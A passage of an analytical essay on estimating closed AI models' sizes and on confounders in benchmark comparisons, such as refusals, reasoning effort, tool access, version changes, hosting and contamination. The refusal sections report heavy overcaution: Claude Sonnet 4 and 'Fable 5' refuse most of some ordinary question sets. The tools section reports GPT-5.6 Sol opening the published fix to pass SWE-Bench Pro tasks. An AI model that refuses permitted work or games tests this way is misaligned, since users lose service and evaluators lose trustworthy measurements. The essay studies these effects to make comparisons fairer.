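The curve's R² is 0.95, and when Nikolić left out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's known size. Half of the curve's estimate therefore serves as one lower bound on a closed model's size.

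A second bound comes from comparing the closed model with each of the 19 open ones. If two models were equally good, each would have an even chance of doing better on any given text. Nikolić tests whether the closed model's lead over the 37 texts is too consistent to be due to chance. The bound is the size of the largest open model that the closed model clearly beats. The published minimum is the higher of the two bounds.

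Because the curve comes from dense models, Nikolić expects it to underestimate the size of MoE models, but an underestimate is still a valid minimum. On 16 open MoE models, the minimum never exceeded the true size, but it ranged from 11 to 86 percent of it. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a method that set the minimum too high for one model in six would still have about a 5 percent chance of being right on all 16.

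For closed models, the minimums include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion each for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Nikolić takes the three matching figures as a sign that OpenAI has stopped making its main models larger. This is weak evidence, because the second bound can only equal the size of one of the 19 open models, and 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A. The three OpenAI models all clearly beat Command A but none of the larger open models, and their true sizes could still be very different. Four of the open MoE models had the same 111-billion minimum, and their actual sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion.

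### The two methods side by side

The table shows nine models that both papers tested. For models missing from Li's main list of estimates, the estimates come from applying Li's line and error factor to the published accuracy. Reasoning was off in every test except Li's test of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

| Model | Minimum (Nikolić) | Estimate (Li) | 90% band (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111B | 2.2T | 0.7T to 6.9T |
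| GPT-5.4 | 111B | 1.1T | 0.3T to 3.4T |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12B | 500B | 160B to 1.6T |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2B | 10B | 3B to 32B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433B | 1.3T | 0.4T to 4.0T |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405B | 770B | 240B to 2.5T |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405B | 49B | 15B to 157B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49B | 28B | 9B to 88B |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (actual size 35B) | 27B | 84B | 26B to 270B |

Most of the estimates that differ widely are still compatible. A minimum of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 allows any larger size, and Li's band covers the sizes that would usually produce the observed accuracy. If GPT-5.4 had a trillion parameters, both results would be right.

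The stated model sizes also fall within the estimated ranges. Qwen 3.5 Flash is larger than its minimum and inside Li's band, although Li's estimate is 2.4 times too high. Li's estimate for Qwen3-Max is 606 billion parameters, and the band extends to 1.9 trillion, so it includes the stated trillion. The band for Grok 3 runs from 0.6 to 6.6 trillion and includes the 3 trillion Musk stated. These three matches are only weak evidence for the estimates, though, because the bands are so wide.

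Claude Sonnet 4 can't have both at least 405 billion parameters and at most 157 billion, so at least one of the methods is badly wrong about it. The conflict is less clear for GPT-4.1 mini. In the tests on open MoE models, the true size was never more than about nine times the estimated minimum. If that held for GPT-4.1 mini, it would have at most about 110 billion parameters, which is below Li's whole band. Closed models may not follow the same pattern, but the two estimates probably can't both be close to the truth.

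### Refusals

Refusals explain most of the disagreement about Claude Sonnet 4. Li's test counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. At the fifth level of difficulty, Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15 percent. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51.1 percent for Sonnet 4. A more cautious refusal policy is a much more likely cause than a loss of that much knowledge. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds.

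The same problem affects trends within a product line. Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The two methods also give conflicting results for Anthropic's smallest models. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, the estimate from Li's line falls from about 78 billion to 28 billion parameters, while Nikolić's minimum rises from 35 billion to 49 billion.

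Asking for the next word of a famous sentence gives a model less reason to refuse, but this method can also underestimate a model's size. A developer worried about copyright could train its model not to recite books, and heavy fine-tuning on code could make the model forget them. Nikolić assumes neither happened. If OpenAI did something like this, it would help explain why the minimum size for GPT-4.1 mini is so far below Li's estimate.

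### Training data

Both methods compare closed models with open ones and assume that the two kinds learned from similar text. If a developer trained its models on more reference works, or repeated its best sources more often, the models would store more facts in the same number of weights, and Li's method would overestimate their size.

The estimates for open models show how large such errors can be. Li's line gives 1.5 trillion parameters for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, 5.4 times its real size of 284 billion. If it overestimated GPT-5.5 by the same factor, that model would have about 870 billion. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its estimate is 2.2 trillion with reasoning on but only 181 billion with it off. The estimate for Hermes 4, a tuned version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, is 58 billion.

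Li left some open models out of the calibration because they refused excessively or post-training had damaged their recall. Excluding them narrowed the band. This would be reasonable if closed models were known to be free of these problems, but that is clearly not the case, at least for refusals.

Nikolić has some evidence for the assumption about shared text. The famous texts that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 across 1,540 pairs of models. For the four obscure works, the correlation is only 0.43. So the famous texts probably have similar relative importance in most companies' data. But if one company trained on all of them twice as often as another, the order would stay the same, and this check wouldn't detect the difference.

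### Knowledge and size

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not be enough to determine its exact size. Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments showed that models of the same size can hold very different numbers of facts, depending on their training text. Li's estimates are best read as the size of a typical open model that would know as much, which Li calls effective capacity. A closed model could have far more parameters but use them less efficiently, or use many of them for images and languages that the test doesn't cover.

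Effective capacity is sometimes more useful than the number of weights for explaining why small models trail. Someone choosing a model for rare drug interactions cares how many facts it has stored, not how many weights that took. Effective capacity is less useful for separating the effect of size from that of training, because a company can raise it with better data. An estimate of effective capacity therefore mixes the rows and columns of the earlier two-by-two table.

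Li's questions can also suggest which closed models share weights. Models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56 percent of the questions both got wrong. By this test, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 look like separate training runs rather than GPT-5 with more post-training, though some of these comparisons rest on only a dozen or so questions. This could help outsiders because two products with the same weights have the same size, so any difference between their scores must come from later training or test conditions, even if their size is unknown.

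### How much larger than an 8B model

If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, it is about 590 times the size of an 8B model. Li's range of roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion would make it 180 to 1,900 times as large. The corrected first version by Sturb and LawrenceC has a range of 256 billion to 8.3 trillion, which would make it 32 to 1,000 times as large. So GPT-5.5 is probably at least 30 times as large as an 8B model, but an estimate based on recall could easily be several times too high or too low.

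These ratios compare total parameters. Neither paper estimates active parameters, which may matter more for reasoning. If GPT-5.5 used the same share of its weights per token as the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, about 3 percent, then 1.5 to 15 trillion total parameters would mean 46 to 460 billion active ones, only 6 to 57 times as many as a dense 8B model uses.

The estimates are too rough to compare open and closed models of equal size. Kimi K3's size falls within the estimated range for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 could be half the size of Kimi K3 or more than five times as large.

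Size estimates also vary widely for the smallest closed models. In the study of app release notes by Nowak and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano led Ministral 8B by 0.17 after both were tuned on the same examples. Nikolić estimates that GPT-4.1 nano has at least 3 billion parameters, while Li estimates about 71 billion, with a range of 22 to 226 billion. If it has around 8 billion, OpenAI's training probably explains most of the 0.17 difference. If it has 70 billion, size could explain much of the difference, and an open model of about that size, tuned on the same examples, would be a fairer comparison.

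## What a closed model's score includes besides its weights

Even if OpenAI published GPT-4.1 nano's parameter count, the model's test scores would still depend on more than its weights. A closed model's provider picks the model version and hardware that handle each API request, may add its own instructions, and may run a safety filter that blocks the question or the answer. A closed model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, or search the web before it replies. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer makes all of these choices themselves.

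The table also includes contamination, which happens in training but can raise a score without any gain in ability.

| Factor | Effect on a closed model's score | Open models affected? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | lowers it | yes, some of them | score all models on the same answered questions |
| Reasoning effort | either way | yes, if they can reason | test several settings |
| Tools that can find the answers | raises it | yes, with the same tools | block access to the answers |
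| Version changes | either way | only on someone else's servers | record the dated version |
| Changes by the host | probably lowers it | yes, on someone else's servers | run the weights locally |
| Contamination | raises it | yes | write new questions |

### Refusals

Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) counted refusals separately. They gave Claude Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 the same questions from eight biomedical test sets, and a program checked the answers against a fixed key. On each of six sets, Fable 5 refused between 8 and 99 percent of the questions. The other three models refused almost no questions on the text-only sets. The table shows the percentage of right answers on three of the eight sets.

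| Test set | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5, refusals counted as wrong | Fable 5, answered questions only | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam questions) | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 52.7 | 54.6 |

Fable 5 came last on MedQA and PubMedQA when refusals were counted as wrong, but first on both when only the questions it answered were counted. The second ranking isn't quite fair either, because Fable 5's MedQA score covers 1,051 questions and GPT-5's covers all 1,273. If the refused questions were harder than average, leaving them out makes Fable 5 look better than it is.

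Fable 5's MedQA score could be anywhere from 79.7 percent, if every refusal counts as wrong, to 97.2 percent, if every refusal counts as right. On PubMedQA, the range is 65 to 85 percent. The other models' scores fall inside both ranges, so Fable 5's rank against them is unclear on these two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, Fable 5 leads even if every refusal counts as wrong. The refused MedQA questions probably weren't especially hard, since all three other models were right on 83 percent of the questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. Comparing the models on only the questions Fable 5 answered would remove most of the doubt and require only the stored answers.

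The most extreme example was RareBench, where the model lists likely rare diseases for a set of symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, so its first guess was right in only 0.4 percent of all cases, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5. Almost any small model tuned on rare diseases would beat Fable 5 on this test, but that would not be evidence about the effect of model size. With a more neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases. Its first guess was right in 39.4 percent of the 104 it answered, but those may have been easier cases.

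According to Anthropic's documentation, when Fable 5's safety filter stops a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers as a fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this, as the API named Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refused items. If Opus 4.8 had answered the refused MedQA questions as accurately as it answered the rest, the combined system would have scored about 96 percent instead of 80. A product with this fallback and an API without it can therefore get very different scores under the same model name.

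Some open models also refuse often, which is why Li left several out when estimating model sizes. A developer can probably train most of this behavior away by tuning an open model on examples that always contain an answer, but a customer can't do the same to Fable 5.

### Reasoning effort

Many models reason in text before they answer, and closed providers usually hide most of that text. The customer chooses an effort level, such as low or high, which affects how much the model reasons. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that customers pay for this reasoning but can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it.

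The reasoning setting can greatly change a closed model's score on some tasks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on solving mazes from images. GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with reasoning off, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium, while Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting.

Reasoning effort also affects scores on narrow labeling tasks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the dictionary sense that matches a word's use in a sentence. Accuracy depended partly on effort, and the researchers argue that comparisons are fair only between models in the same effort tier. The best models scored about 95 percent, so they had little room to improve.

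More reasoning can also hurt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), models rated how well sets of software tests cover what they should. GPT-5 Nano's average error was 9.7 points at low effort and 17.0 at high effort. The error of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b also rose, from 14.0 to 15.8. So no single effort level is best for every closed model.

Reasoning effort matters for the relation-labeling test, in which small tuned models beat GPT-5.4. Christou and Tsoumakas left the effort at its default and limited each answer to 64 tokens, far too few for a long chain of reasoning. When neither side got worked examples, the best tuned model led by 12.8 points, about twice the average gain from reasoning in the study of faulty citations. More effort would therefore probably have narrowed the lead without eliminating it. The maze results make this less certain, because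 they show that GPT-5.4 can depend heavily on reasoning when a task needs many steps.

The names of reasoning settings aren't comparable between companies. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models carry out data work for large companies, reports that "medium" runs as "high" on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while "extra-high" runs as "high" on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. Running every model at "medium" would give some of them more reasoning than others. In that test, going from high to extra-high raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models by between 1.9 and 11.5 points.

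A fair test would try several effort levels and report all of them. Reporting only each model's best level would introduce a new bias, because the best of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one. *Bench the Weights* (2026), a test of finding faults in neural networks, shows how noisy such scores can be. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49 percent at low effort, 35 at medium and 50 at extra-high, a pattern that probably reflects chance more than effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18 and 28 percent in two runs at the same setting, a larger gap than the one between its average scores at any two settings. The tester should therefore choose the effort level on separate practice questions, just as someone tuning a small model should choose the learning rate without looking at the test.

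### Tools that can find the answer

A model with tools can sometimes look up the answer to a test task. Sun and colleagues studied this with SWE-Bench Pro, in which a model has to fix a fault in a real software project. The original test environment includes the project's history, which can contain the developers' eventual fix. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that fix in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and in 75 percent at extra-high effort.

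Sun and colleagues then deleted the history and blocked most of the internet, but kept the same tasks and scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. The published percentages fit a sample of 44 tasks, so the drop would be about eight tasks, and its exact size is uncertain because the sample is small. But all eight models, four of them open, scored lower in the corrected environment at their highest effort. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008).

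In the original environment, a model's score could therefore rise with effort partly because the model searched harder for the published fix. Someone comparing a closed model that has these tools with a small open model that doesn't would mistake the resulting gain for better programming.

On the Japanese finance exams, letting models search the web for the law but not the answer keys narrowed the gap between closed and open models. An accountant would also look up the law, so a test that allows this may be more realistic than one that doesn't. The tester should block only the answers and give every model the same tools.

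### Versions behind one name

A provider can change a closed model without changing its name. The effects of updates are easier to see in open models, whose versions have separate names. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in post-training. In Chargeishvili's test of FORM programming, GLM-5.3 solved 67.8 percent of the fully specified calculations, down from 75.5 percent for GLM-5.2. On the complex multi-step tasks it solved 59.1 percent, up from 50.0 percent, though there were only 22 of these. If a closed provider made a similar update under an unchanged name, a tester could see a score drop by almost 8 points without knowing why.

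Christou and Tsoumakas collected GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in early April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers. They didn't fix the provider or record which provider and model version answered each request. If someone repeats the test and GPT-5.4 scores 0.75 instead of 0.69, they won't be able to tell from the records whether the cause was a newer version, a different provider, a new default effort level or ordinary randomness. Christou and Tsoumakas published all the answers, so anyone can recheck the scoring, and they recommend that later studies record the provider and the version.

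Recording a dated version is easy when the provider offers one. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, a test of Quebec French, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) list GPT-4.1 with its date, April 14, 2025, but they tested Grok 3 as "Grok-3-latest", which gives no date. Even a dated name is only what the provider reports. Okonkwo and colleagues logged the model name returned with each answer but didn't treat it as proof of which model had produced the answer. Once a provider retires a version, outsiders can't run it again, whereas anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights.

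### The same open model on different hosts

Many companies sell access to open models they host, and some may save money by compressing the weights or substituting a smaller model trained on the original's outputs. To detect such changes, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected answers from a hosted model and from a reference copy of the weights, then tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial Llama services differed from the reference. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag only one or two of 31 hosts serving the unmodified model.

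A test can flag a host that hasn't replaced or compressed the model. *AgentProv* finds that hosts often add their own instructions to each request, which changes the text enough to cause these false alarms in text-based tests. It looks instead at which tools a model chooses, because the added instructions affect those choices much less. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detected most replacements among 16 models with only 250 requests per audit, but changed settings could also trigger the alarm when the model was the same. Such changes can matter as much as a different model to someone comparing scores.

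These tests also miss some changes. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study in which audits based on a model's outputs were unreliable when a host compressed the model or replaced it for only some of the requests.

A newer audit by the Chinese company Tencent, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), shows that answers from seven hosted services deviated from the reference by different amounts. The audit sent the same prompts to hosted models many times and used the responses to estimate the probability of each answer. These deviations don't show how much a host's score would drop on a particular task, though compressing a model or substituting a smaller one would usually lower it.

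A small tuned model that runs on the researcher's own machine avoids these problems, but the large open models it is compared with may not. If a tuned 8B model narrowly beats a hosted model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the host may have caused part of the gap. Running the large model locally removes that doubt, as long as the copy works. *Broken on Arrival* documents broken compressed copies in public model collections.

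Outsiders can't run the same check on a closed developer's own service, because the developer has the only reference copy. A customer could use Miao's method to compare a reseller's version of GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's, but not to find out whether OpenAI's version is compressed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that developers too may have a financial reason to serve a cheaper version without telling anyone, but it doesn't present this incentive as evidence that any developer does so.

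### Contamination

A model that saw the test questions in training may remember the answers. The Quebec French study shows how hard this is to rule out. Its test has 4,633 regional expressions, and for each one the model chooses among ten definitions, nine of which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made up. Closed models averaged 83 percent and open models 35 percent, even though Beauchemin and colleagues had left out the lowest scorers, all of them open.

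Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the closed models' higher scores to larger and more varied training data, and partly to model size. They warn that the training data might include the dictionaries and websites they used to build the test, which they couldn't check because the developers keep that data secret.

Several large open models did about as well as the average closed one. Open models also scored high in the group's broader French benchmark.

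| Model | Parameters | Quebec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, average | mostly secret | 83% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | about 1 trillion | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.5 (open) | 358 billion | 83.0% |
| Command A (open) | 111 billion | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base (open) | 14.8 billion | 57.4% |

Qwen3-14B did best among the open models the researchers could run on their own graphics cards. The 12 open models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged about 76 percent. Most of the published 48-point gap is therefore between large and small models, and much less is between closed and open ones. Contamination is still possible, because a large model has more room to memorize a dictionary and the large open models' training data is also secret.

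It isn't obvious what should count as contamination on a vocabulary test, because reading a dictionary is a legitimate way to learn what an expression means. But the right answers use definitions from dictionaries and websites, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could therefore choose the right answer by recognizing its wording, without being able to use the expression in a sentence. Rewriting the right answers and asking what the expression means in a new sentence would help separate memory of the wording from knowledge of the expression.

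The made-up definitions could also have favored OpenAI's models, which might recognize text written by a related model, but the results show little sign of this. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 95.4 percent, while GPT-5 scored 87.9 percent and GPT-4o-mini itself scored 73.9 percent.

The usual remedy is to write questions after the model's training data ends, as the Japanese finance benchmark did by using recent exams. This works only if developers report that date, and they reported it for none of the nine open models on that benchmark. It also stops working once the questions are public and the next generation of models trains on them. For many subjects, new questions are still about old facts; for example, someone could write a question about a Quebec expression tomorrow, but the dictionary that defines it dates from 2009.

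New exams can also resemble old ones, so a model trained on ten years of past exams will have an advantage on the next one. Such training is closer to legitimate practice than to memorizing answers, and Wang and Heckel's experiments on task familiarity suggest that the advantage resembles what a small model gains from fine-tuning.

A better test would pair old questions with new ones of the same difficulty and compare how much each model's score drops. If the closed model's score dropped by 10 points and the open model's by 2, contamination would probably explain up to 8 points of the closed model's lead on the old questions. Matching the difficulty is hard because contamination may also affect the model scores normally used to measure it, so people who have seen neither set would have to answer both.
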